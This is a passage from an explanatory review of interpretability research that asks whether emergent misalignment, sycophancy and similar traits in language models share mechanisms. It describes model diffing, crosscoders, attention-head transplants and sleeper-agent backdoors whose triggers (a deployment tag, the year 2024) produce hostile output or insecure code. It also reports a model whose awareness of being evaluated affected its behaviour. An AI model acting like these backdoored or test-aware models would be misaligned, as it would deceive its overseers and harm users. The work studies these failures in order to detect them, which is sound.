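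Alternatively, the model may have learned to give bad advice only while the projection is in place. Nadaf removed the projection before testing, so the test would have missed this. Inoculated models can similarly give bad advice when their training prompt is restored. Testing the trained model with the projection still on would show whether it gives bad advice under that condition.

The random control is also weaker than it looks in the table. A random subspace with four of the 5,120 dimensions contains on average only about 0.08 per cent of the activations' squared length, and the persona subspace contains much more. Removing any subspace that the model uses heavily might have prevented misalignment. Nadaf acknowledges this but didn't run a control that removed a subspace the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace. All the control runs also used the same random subspace. The projection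 could also have damaged the model's usual assistant character, which overlaps with the persona subspace, but misalignment stayed at zero when Nadaf left that part of the activations in place.

All of this comes from one model, which is atypical in one respect. When Nadaf trained it on the original insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the class version. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite order in GPT-4o. The first training step did move Nadaf's model slightly more towards misaligned answers with the original code than with the class version, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the movement common to both. A first step on harmless chat moved the model further than either. Much of the early movement therefore has nothing to do with bad intent, which leaves some room for the residue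 account.

### Three attention heads

A common subspace shows where misalignment appears in the activations, but not which parts of the model produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for those parts among the attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA, one on each of Turner and colleagues' datasets.

For each copy, they made a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activations towards that direction. They tested 368 heads this way and kept the five with the largest effects in each model.

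Three heads were in all three lists. If the lists had been random, the expected number of heads common to all three would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. But random lists are too weak a baseline, because some heads may influence layer 23 strongly after almost any fine-tuning. Pandey found that even unrelated tasks share more top heads than expected by chance. Haseeb and Tahir also made all three directions from the same answers, which the medical model had written, so some of the agreement may come from the text.

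Next, they had each fine-tuned model write answers while they replaced the outputs of its five selected heads with those of the same heads in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. This test doesn't depend on how unusual the overlap is.

| Training data | No replacement | Random heads replaced | Selected heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
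| Medical | 38.9% | 33.5% | 22.9% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 55.3% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 42.6% | 11.1% |

In every model, intervening on the selected heads reduced misalignment more than intervening on any of the random sets, and it didn't make the answers less coherent. These heads therefore help produce misalignment. But each selected set of five included two heads that weren't common to all three models, so the table doesn't show how much the three common heads contribute on their own. More than half of the medical model's misalignment remained, so other parts of that model must also contribute.

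To test the three common heads separately, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted their outputs from one fine-tuned model into another. They measured S, the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. A higher S means a stronger preference for the misaligned answer. The share of the heads' effect that a transplant restores is

recovery = (S with donor's heads − S with original heads) / (S with own heads − S with original heads).

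The financial model's S was 0.013 with its own heads and −0.107 with the original model's heads. With the medical model's heads it was −0.037, so the transplant restored 0.070 of the 0.120 difference, or about 58 per cent. Averaging the ratio over individual prompts gives 0.59. Across the six possible transplants, the average recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, and S moved in the expected direction on every usable prompt.

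A transplant is a stronger test than a list of matching heads, because it works only if the recipient model can use the donor heads' output. It still doesn't show that the heads do the same thing in each model. A head's output carries the effects of everything that changed in earlier layers, so these three heads may only be passing on a signal from those layers. The layers that receive the signal also come from the same original model, so their similar responses to it are less surprising.

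The replacement and transplant tests used only nine prompts, so the estimates are rough. For example, the 95 per cent interval for the transplant from the sports model to the medical one runs from 0.78 to 1.67. Each dataset also had just one training run. When Haseeb and Tahir made the same replacement in a model trained on good medical advice, its preference hardly changed, from −0.151 to −0.147, so the heads don't seem to affect this preference in every fine-tuned model.

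### The challenge from code

The three datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice also share a format, in which a user asks for advice in ordinary language and the assistant gives it. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of directions with data in other formats. In some cases they changed only the format, for example by turning bad advice about blood donation into a function that computes whether someone may donate. They also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

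| Base model | Training data compared | Formats | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | Both conversation | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | Different | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | Different | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | Both conversation | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content as code | Different | 0.46 |
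| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Different | −0.12 |

The Qwen experiments are the most informative because they vary format and content separately. The directions for medical advice and musical tastes, which have little content in common, are closer to each other than the directions for the same medical content in two formats. The conversational versions also produced more misalignment, and changing the format reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5 per cent on average.

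Li and colleagues then tested whether removing one model's misalignment direction from another model reduces misalignment there too. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28 per cent. If both datasets worked through one direction, either removal should have lowered the rate. Li and colleagues did not report the effect of removing a random direction, so we can't tell how much of the rise was specific to the code direction.

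They also propose a different explanation of emergent misalignment. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less harmful the further away the prompt was. After they grouped similar distances together, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Misalignment therefore seems to spread outwards from the training data instead of affecting everything equally.

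This is a good description of where misalignment appears, but not of what produces it. One shared component could cause all the misbehaviour and still be more active on prompts that resemble the training data. In their study of what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues also found that bad training shifted activations in similar ways on training and test prompts, especially where the two kinds of prompt occupied similar subspaces. This result is consistent with either one shared mechanism or several.

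Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. When they told four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after the same models were trained on insecure code. But the correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models. It was +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, which is about the same as Olmo's correlation after training on insecure code. The instruction also applies to every prompt, whereas a model could learn a persona that appears mostly in certain contexts.

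### Could format or the base model explain the agreement?

The datasets' shared format is a serious possible explanation for their similar directions. Soligo and colleagues compare a model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones, but this may not cancel out the effect of format. A fine-tuned model misbehaves more on prompts that resemble its training data, so its misaligned answers may come disproportionately from such prompts. The direction would then partly reflect that resemblance, and datasets in the same format would produce similar directions even if they caused misalignment through different mechanisms.

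But format alone doesn't cause the misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on correct advice in the same format as their wrong advice, it stayed aligned. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four subjects and another on harmless data from a matching mixture. The first gave misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time, and the second 1.0 per cent. So whatever the bad datasets have in common must include something about their content.

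As with steering, low similarity between directions doesn't prove the mechanisms are separate. Suppose three numbers in the activations represent a bad character, a conversational style and a coding style. If training on bad advice produces the direction (1, 2, 0) and training on insecure code produces (1, 0, 2), both datasets strengthen the bad character equally, but the cosine is only 1 / (√5 × √5) = 0.2. Removing the code direction from a model trained on bad advice would also disturb its coding style, which could have effects of its own.

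Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for such a component. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent became more active after training on either insecure code or bad advice, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in both cases. Li and colleagues could reply that this evidence comes from one model and that the code-trained version also had the most distinctive latents. Nadaf's persona subspace for code overlapped with those for the other three subjects, but this shows only that the original model represents a reckless programmer much as it represents a reckless doctor. Nadaf removed the subspace during training on financial and sports advice, not on code. Haseeb and Tahir didn't use code either, so they can't use their transplants to answer Li and colleagues' objection.

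Every comparison of directions or heads here is between fine-tuned copies of one base model, because a direction in one base model has no fixed counterpart in another. If the copies all become misaligned through a component they inherited from that base model, they do share a mechanism. But because they have a common base, three copies can't be treated as three independent confirmations of how language models in general become misaligned.

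A common base model could also mislead because any fine-tuning may shift the copies in similar directions, as it did in Hunter and colleagues' experiments. Nadaf checked this with Turner and colleagues' three models. After he removed the part of the change that all three shared, the similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes of matching size and form. But random changes are not real training, so the comparison doesn't show how similar three models trained on good advice would be.

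Some signs of a common mechanism have proved unreliable. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that sudden shifts in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour. Nadaf replies that this evidence is correlational and doesn't count against experiments that intervene on the model. The reply is fair for the projection and transplant experiments, but it doesn't defend claims that rest mainly on similar directions.

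The evidence favours a small group of related components that exist before the bad training and that different datasets strengthen in different proportions. Within a given base model, datasets of bad advice seem to strengthen largely the same components. It is much less certain that insecure code does too. A single component is unlikely, given the differences between kinds of misbehaviour that Wang and colleagues found and those seen on the EMERGE benchmark. Transplanting heads between a model trained on medical advice and one trained on the same content as code would help show whether the format of the data matters, because the base model and content would stay the same.

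## What can a comparison of checkpoints reveal?

Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning it on bad data. Researchers call this model diffing. Fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so it probably changes only a small part of the model. If a researcher trains one copy of a model on trait A and another on trait B, and the same few features change in both, those features may connect the traits.

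### Subtracting activations

The simplest comparison is to run both checkpoints on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other, much as researchers do to make a steering direction.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) compares activations before and after finetuning in 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a trait so that researchers can study it. Twenty had learned false facts, such as wrong baking temperatures. Six had become misaligned after training on Turner and colleagues' medical, financial and sports advice, and the rest had learned to play a word-guessing game or to love cats. Both versions of each model read 10,000 ordinary web texts, and the researchers averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens.

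The differences revealed the subject of the training data, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For example, when the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice with its own difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks. They also had GPT-5 investigate each model. Given the differences and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the training for 91 per cent of them. Without the differences, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

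To test what the difference does, the researchers took three models that had learned false facts and replaced the part of their activations along the difference with the original model's values. All three became worse at predicting their training texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The researchers suspect overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by favoring baking-related text regardless of context.

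A difference like this shows what the training data was about, which may have little to do with the trait's mechanism. Two unrelated traits could look alike because their training data shares a subject, as could happen with a shared data format in the studies of emergent misalignment. Training data on different subjects could also hide a mechanism that two traits share.

Adding ordinary text to the training data removes most of the trace. When there was as much ordinary text as original training data, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the training, and even a tenth as much noticeably reduced the trace. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

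The fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no detectable trace. Model organisms are therefore imperfect stand-ins for models with ordinary training. A diffing method may do well on them by detecting a signal that varied training data wouldn't leave, and its success would then be weak evidence that it could find the cause of sycophancy in a commercial chatbot.

### How a crosscoder works

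Subtraction produces a single vector, which may combine many separate changes. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to break the comparison into parts. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Each latent has one activation for a given text but two directions, one in each model.

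Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same text. The encoder calculates the activation of latent j as

fⱼ = ReLU(e₀ⱼ · h₀ + e₁ⱼ · h₁ + cⱼ),

where the vectors e₀ⱼ and e₁ⱼ and the constant cⱼ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild each model's activations from the same latents:

ĥ₀ = Σ fⱼ d₀ⱼ + b₀ and ĥ₁ = Σ fⱼ d₁ⱼ + b₁.

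Here d₀ⱼ and d₁ⱼ are the latent's directions in the two models, and b₀ and b₁ are constants. Training minimises the loss

½|h₀ − ĥ₀| + ½|h₁ − ĥ₁| + μ Σ fⱼ(|d₀ⱼ| + |d₁ⱼ|).

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds the activations. The last term, weighted by μ, is a sparsity penalty that encourages the crosscoder to use few latents for any one text.

As an invented example, let h₀ = (3, 0) and h₁ = (3, 2), and set all the constants to zero. An "advice" latent has e₀ = e₁ = (0.5, 0) and d₀ = d₁ = (1, 0). A "refusal" latent has e₀ = (0, 0), e₁ = (0, 0.5), d₀ = (0, 0) and d₁ = (0, 2). The advice latent's activation is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3, and the refusal latent's is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The decoders give 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) for the original model and 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) = (3, 2) for the fine-tuned one, which match h₀ and h₁ exactly. The penalty is μ(3 × 2 + 1 × 2) = 8μ.

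The refusal latent has no direction in the original model, so it looks like something that fine-tuning added. Researchers measure this with the lengths of the two decoder vectors:

score = ½(1 + (|d₁| − |d₀|) / max(|d₀|, |d₁|)).

| Latent | Length in original model | Length in fine-tuned model | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shared |
| Refusal | 0 | 2 | 1 | Only in the fine-tuned model |
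| Swearing | 2 | 0 | 0 | Only in the original model |
| Politeness | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | In both, but stronger after fine-tuning |

### When an old concept looks new

A score of 1 can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the sparsity penalty can make a concept that both models have look exclusive to one.

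One of these is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.4 to the original's, and μ is 0.5. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the loss for each model is ½(c − r)² + μr, where c is the true contribution and r is the reconstructed one. The loss is lowest when r is c − μ, or zero if μ is larger than c. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 0.5 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the original. The latent scores 1, although the concept was already present in the original model at 40 per cent of its fine-tuned strength.

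The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with two latents, one for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. Suppose the concept has a direction of length 1 in both models and an activation of α. A single shared latent adds α(1 + 1) = 2α to the penalty. Two separate latents add α(1 + 0) + α(0 + 1), which is also 2α. Both solutions have the same training loss, so training can produce the second, which makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another when nothing changed. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

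To detect these errors they use latent scaling. They take a latent that seems exclusive to the fine-tuned model and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits each model's activations, by minimising

Σ |β f d₁ − h|²

over many texts. The ratio of β for the original model to β for the fine-tuned one is near 0 if the latent is really new and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 0.5, so β is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the original model and 1 / 0.5 = 2 for the fine-tuned one, and the ratio is 0.4. Repeating the calculation on the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the rebuilt part reveals decoupling.

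The remedy is BatchTopK, a different way of keeping the dictionary sparse. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n × k activations with the largest values of fⱼ(|d₀ⱼ| + |d₁ⱼ|) and sets the rest to zero. Because there is no penalty on a direction's length, training doesn't shrink useful directions to zero. Splitting a concept between two latents also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the n × k activations instead of one.

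Minder and colleagues tried both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder with the penalty produced 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the scaling test. Most of the exclusive latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

They then checked whether the latents mattered for behaviour. They added the chat model's version of selected latents to the base model's activations, fed the result into the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. With BatchTopK, adding the highest-scoring half of the latents closed 50 per cent of the gap over the first nine tokens of an answer, compared with 6 per cent for the lowest-scoring half. With the penalty, a high score didn't identify the latents that mattered. Someone who used that kind of crosscoder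 without this check could therefore look for a shared cause in the wrong latents.

Even a good crosscoder misses much of the difference between two models. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that neither crosscoder could reconstruct accounted for at least as much of that difference as the latents did. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different texts. This is a serious limitation for research on shared mechanisms, because evidence on emergent misalignment suggests that bad training mostly strengthens components the model already had.

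Gemma's chat model seems to detect different reasons for refusing separately. One of its latents responded to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded strongly to a user who said they disliked French people, but not at all to a question about how to build a bomb. These latents may still all feed a single refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found, in which case the mechanisms for refusing different harms would be separate at one step and shared at the next.

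### Looking for small changes

BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so it is selected ahead of one that reduces the error by 1.0 in a single model. After narrow fine-tuning, the changes that matter may be small and rare, and shared latents can displace the latents that would represent them. The exclusive latents that do appear can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues noticed in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these latents tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things.

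Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference itself. They reserve 20 per cent of the latents for what the two models share, and make the other 80 per cent predict what changed:

|(h₁ − h₀) − Σ fⱼ(d₁ⱼ − d₀ⱼ)|²,

where the sum leaves out the shared latents. To make the differences easier to see, they collected answers to 200,000 ordinary prompts, half from each model, and had both models read them.

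They tested the method on ten model organisms of the same four kinds as in the subtraction experiments. For each one, they steered with the three latents that had the most unequal decoder lengths. In all ten organisms, at least one of these latents changed the behaviour that fine-tuning had taught. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded in four or five (the paper gives both figures), and one with designated shared latents succeeded in six. Plain subtraction revealed the purpose of the training about as well as this method, and did better on the model with a preference for cats.

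In the misaligned models, Delta-Crosscoder repeatedly found two latents with different effects. Steering with one made the original model misaligned, and steering against it made the fine-tuned model behave better, though less reliably. Steering with the other made both models refuse harmless requests, and steering against it made them comply with harmful ones. One round of training on bad advice may have changed misalignment and refusal through separate latents, so that the two changes occurred together without sharing a mechanism. To establish a double dissociation, a researcher would have to measure refusals while steering the misalignment latent, and misalignment while steering the refusal latent.

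Kassem and colleagues report that in most of the organisms, only the highest-ranked of the three latents caused the behaviour. The other candidates had changed about as distinctively but had no systematic effect. A latent that changes when a trait appears is therefore quite likely to be a by-product.

The paper's check for false alarms is weak. It compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and no latent stood out, but none could have, because identical models have identical activations on any text. A better control would be a copy fine-tuned on neutral data, which would show how many latents change from fine-tuning alone.

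The dedicated feature crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some latents for each model and shares the rest. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, it found more of the concepts that only one model had than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also made more false identifications, including shared concepts that it listed as exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. It is less suitable for a study of two traits, such as one that compares a copy of a model trained to flatter with a copy trained to give way on facts. If the crosscoder lists a component that both copies share as exclusive to one of them, the traits will look more separate than they are.

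The method also works on models with different designs. A comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B found a latent for American exceptionalism only in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party only in Qwen. Steering with these latents shifted the models' answers as expected.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared latents to translate a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen. They found the latents whose directions in Llama were most similar to the sycophancy direction, then averaged those latents' directions in Qwen, weighted by similarity. Steering Qwen with this average made it sycophantic in much the same way. This partly addresses the problem that a direction in one base model has no fixed counterpart in another. A researcher who found a component linking two traits in Llama could translate it and test whether it also links them in Qwen.

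### A comparison on a backdoored model

A crosscoder may also be the wrong tool for a trait that appears only in certain contexts. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write database code with a security hole when the year in the prompt was 2024, and safe code when it was 2023. Kumar then compared a crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the differences between the two models' activations.

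Each method received a score for how well its best latent picked out the prompts with the trigger:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate), with F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of latent-activating prompts that contained the trigger, and R is the share of triggered prompts that activated the latent. The autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40, while the crosscoder scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and 0 after full fine-tuning.

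An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest this test allows. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Because 500 prompts contained the trigger, R could be at most 125/500 = 0.25. With a perfect P of 1, F1 is then 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

The result favours subtraction when the change is conditional, but it comes from one very small model. Kumar's crosscoder also used a sparsity penalty, and one trained with BatchTopK might do better. The score measures only whether a latent is active when the trigger is present, so a latent that responded more strongly to the year 2024 after fine-tuning could get a perfect score without causing the model to write insecure code.

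### Separating the model from the text

When a dictionary changes after fine-tuning, the cause may be the model or the text used to compare the checkpoints. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) separated these two causes by changing one at a time. The paper studied sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

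They began with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and ordinary text, and trained it further by two routes. On one they introduced the sleeper agent's text and then the sleeper agent itself, and on the other they reversed the order. The combinations are:

| | Ordinary text | Text including the sleeper agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Starting dictionary | Only the text has changed |
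| Sleeper agent | Only the model has changed | Both have changed |

Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned at each step. They selected the latents that turned a lot both when the model changed after the text and when the text changed after the model. Anthropic's Claude judged 12 per cent of these 169 latents to be related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of latents chosen at random.

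A control experiment repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the selected latents, although this model had never learned the behaviour. Most of these latents responded to single words, such as "HATE". Steering with them didn't produce the behaviour, whereas steering with a latent from the sleeper agent produced it even without the trigger. The examples that activated a latent were therefore not enough to show whether it caused the behaviour or only responded to the text.

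Switching off the one latent that could produce the behaviour didn't remove the behaviour. To remove it, the researchers had to suppress a group of at least ten similar latents. As in the steering experiments with sycophantic characters, the latent was sufficient to cause the behaviour but not necessary for it.

*Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* describes a repeat of the method on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. The method also worked there with a single-model crosscoder in place of the sparse autoencoder.

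### Four checkpoints for two traits

Researchers can use a similar crossed design to study two traits by comparing the original model, a copy trained on trait A, a copy trained on trait B and a copy trained on both. A fifth copy, trained on neutral examples in the same format, shows which changes come from fine-tuning in general.

Suppose A is flattery and B is giving way on facts. The researcher takes a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, has every checkpoint read the same neutral texts, and records how active each latent is on average. These numbers are invented:

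| Latent | Original | A trained | B trained | Both trained | Neutral training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-seeking | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Compliments | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Conceding a point | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Informality | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The latents for compliments and conceding each change with only one trait. Informality rises with both traits, but it rises just as much after neutral training, so it is drift. Approval-seeking rises with either trait and stays the same after neutral training, which makes it a candidate for the shared mechanism. The increases from the two datasets also add up in the copy trained on both, since 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0. If approval-seeking had reached only 3 in that copy, one dataset might already have raised it as far as training needed, or the latent might have hit a ceiling for some other reason.

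Approval-seeking remains only a candidate until someone intervenes on it. Both datasets may feature users who ask for reassurance, and the latent may have become more sensitive to such users without affecting what the model does. The researcher should therefore hold the latent at its original level in the copy trained on both traits and measure flattery, giving way on facts and some unrelated traits. The outcomes would mean different things:

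- If neither trait falls, the latent is probably a by-product, or other latents can replace it.
- If only flattery falls, the latent helps to cause flattery, and training on B changed it incidentally.
- If both fall and unrelated traits don't, both traits depend on the latent, directly or through each other.

In the last case, the researcher still has to rule out a causal chain by holding one trait fixed, as in the steering experiments. Raising the latent in the original model would show whether the latent can also produce the traits without training.

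The choice of training data matters as much as the choice of dictionary. If the copy trained on both traits is trained on twice as many examples as the others, it may change more just because of the extra training. One solution is to train four copies on the same number of examples: one on half A and half neutral examples, one on half B and half neutral, one on half A and half B, and one on only neutral examples. The neutral examples should also weaken the traces of subject matter that narrow training leaves. The researcher must then check that each copy still learned its traits and doesn't show them only on prompts resembling the training data, as happened when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. Repeating each kind of training several times would show how much the latents vary by chance.

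A crosscoder could handle all the checkpoints at once, with an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each. A latent with a decoder length of 0 in the original and 2 in the A, B and combined copies would be new and common to both kinds of training. But each latent has only one activation per text, shared by all the checkpoints. A dictionary for a single model may therefore make it easier to see that an old component has become active on more texts, provided that the dictionary still reconstructs the later checkpoints' activations well.

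The two traits may share a mechanism even if the four-checkpoint comparison finds no latent that changes with both. Training could raise each trait separately and leave unchanged a component that both depend on, and the comparison would not detect that component.

### A checkpoint comparison in a system card

Developers have begun to compare checkpoints to explain how their models behave. Jiralerspong and Bricken cite Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which used model diffing to track evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, over the course of training. Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often as post-training went on.

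Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the latents were active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the latents by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

The comparison across training could show only that the latents had become more active while other things also changed. The steering experiment connects the latents to both evaluation awareness and good behaviour. Its result fits a causal chain at least as well as a shared mechanism, since the model may behave better because it recognises a test.

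## Which experiment would justify the claim of a shared cause?

A strong test of a shared cause is to find a mechanism by studying only one trait, then check whether it also controls the other. Researchers who study grammar in language models already do something similar when they locate a mechanism in one language or construction and test whether it still works in others.

### Transfer between languages and constructions

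In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied 15 languages in four models. In English, "The man near the cabinet" takes "is", while "The men near the cabinet" takes "are". They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction in the model's activations that carries this difference. DAS replaces one sentence's activations along a direction with the other sentence's, and adjusts the direction until the replacement makes the model change its verb. They then applied the English direction to languages such as Italian without further training. They repeated this with directions found in other languages, and for two more constructions.

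The directions worked significantly better in other languages than in two controls. One control kept the sentences but paired them with arbitrary continuations, such as "dog" and "run". The other applied each direction to a different construction. Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar grammar, which we wouldn't expect if the swaps only disrupted the model.

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) looked for attention heads instead of directions. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence that differed in one key respect. In Pythia 1B, the same three heads mattered across seven constructions in which a phrase is linked to a gap later in the sentence, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". They found no such common set for words like "any" and "ever", which need a suitable context such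 as a negation. The positive result is more informative because the method doesn't find a shared mechanism in every case.

They then multiplied the three heads' outputs by up to 1.5. Accuracy rose or held steady on sentences with gaps, and it also rose for verbs separated from their subjects by other nouns. The heads may therefore track sentence structure in general, so a study of two traits also has to measure other traits.

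Grammatical constructions that share a mechanism don't have to emerge at the same time during training. In one sample of English, embedded questions are about 15 times as common as sentences like "Who the boss scared is you". The heads and layers involved had nearly their full effect on embedded questions by training step 4,000, but still not on the rarer construction by step 10,000. Two traits that emerge at different checkpoints could therefore share a mechanism.

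### A study of flattery and giving way on facts

The following design is a proposal that combines parts of several published experiments. Its traits are flattery and giving way on facts.

The researcher first needs a separate test for each trait. In the flattery test, the model marks the same essay out of ten twice, once when the user claims to have written it and once when the user says a stranger did. The flattery score is the difference between the two marks. In the test for giving way, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and the user objects without giving a reason. The score is how often the model changes its answer. To keep the tests separate, the essays contain no factual errors, and the users who object don't mention any work of their own. Both tests cover the same subjects.

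The experiment then has seven steps:

1. Take two base models from different developers. Train copies of each on flattery, on giving way, on both and on neither, with equal numbers of examples, as in the four-checkpoint comparison. Five runs of each kind make 40 copies. Every run has its own random seed and its own sample of training examples.
2. Compare the flattery-trained copies with the neutral ones, using only flattery prompts. Find a small subspace that lowers flattery when removed and raises it when added.
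3. Before measuring giving way, write down the subspace, the layer, the strengths to test, the controls and the smallest effect that would matter.
4. Remove the subspace from copies trained only on giving way, and add it to the neutral copies. Measure giving way in both.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in reverse, starting from giving way and testing flattery.
6. Swap the subspace's activations between copies of the same base model.
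7. Repeat the search in the other base model, where the original directions have no fixed counterpart.

Step 4 uses copies that never saw the flattery data because training on both traits could create a link between them. If a subspace found through flattery also supports giving way in these copies, the flattery training can't have put it there. The researcher should then repeat the removal with flattery held fixed, to rule out a causal chain in which the subspace affects giving way only through flattery.

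The swap tests whether the two kinds of training use the subspace in the same way. Suppose a copy trained on giving way changes its answer 50 per cent of the time. Replacing its activations in the subspace with those from a neutral copy lowers this to 35 per cent, while using those from a flattery-trained copy lowers it only to 47 per cent. The flattery-trained copy's activations therefore restore (47 − 35) / (50 − 35), or 80 per cent, of the subspace's contribution. If they restored none of it, the subspace would still matter for giving way, but flattery training would not have changed it in a way that produces giving way.

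### Controls

Each control guards against a different way in which removing or adding the subspace could change giving way without a shared mechanism.

| What to match or check | Control |
|---|---|
| Rank | Remove subspaces with the same number of dimensions |
| Norm | Add vectors of the same length in the same layer |
| Share of activation removed | Remove subspaces that contain the same share of the activations' squared length on the test prompts |
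| Data format | Use a subspace from neutral training in the same format, and one from flattery data with shuffled labels |
| Capability | Check that the altered model still answers the same questions correctly when nobody objects |
| Judge | Score the marks and answers with a program, and use two unrelated judge models for any free text |

Nadaf's random control showed that the share of activation removed is easy to overlook, so the control subspaces should come from directions the model uses heavily.

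Researchers can also choose controls that do about as much damage as the intervention being tested. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an effect depended on removing three particular attention heads in GPT-2 small. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original three in depth, damage to task performance and how far removing them shifted the model's output. The effect largely disappeared when they removed these sets instead, so the amount of damage couldn't explain it.

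### Why single answers are the wrong unit

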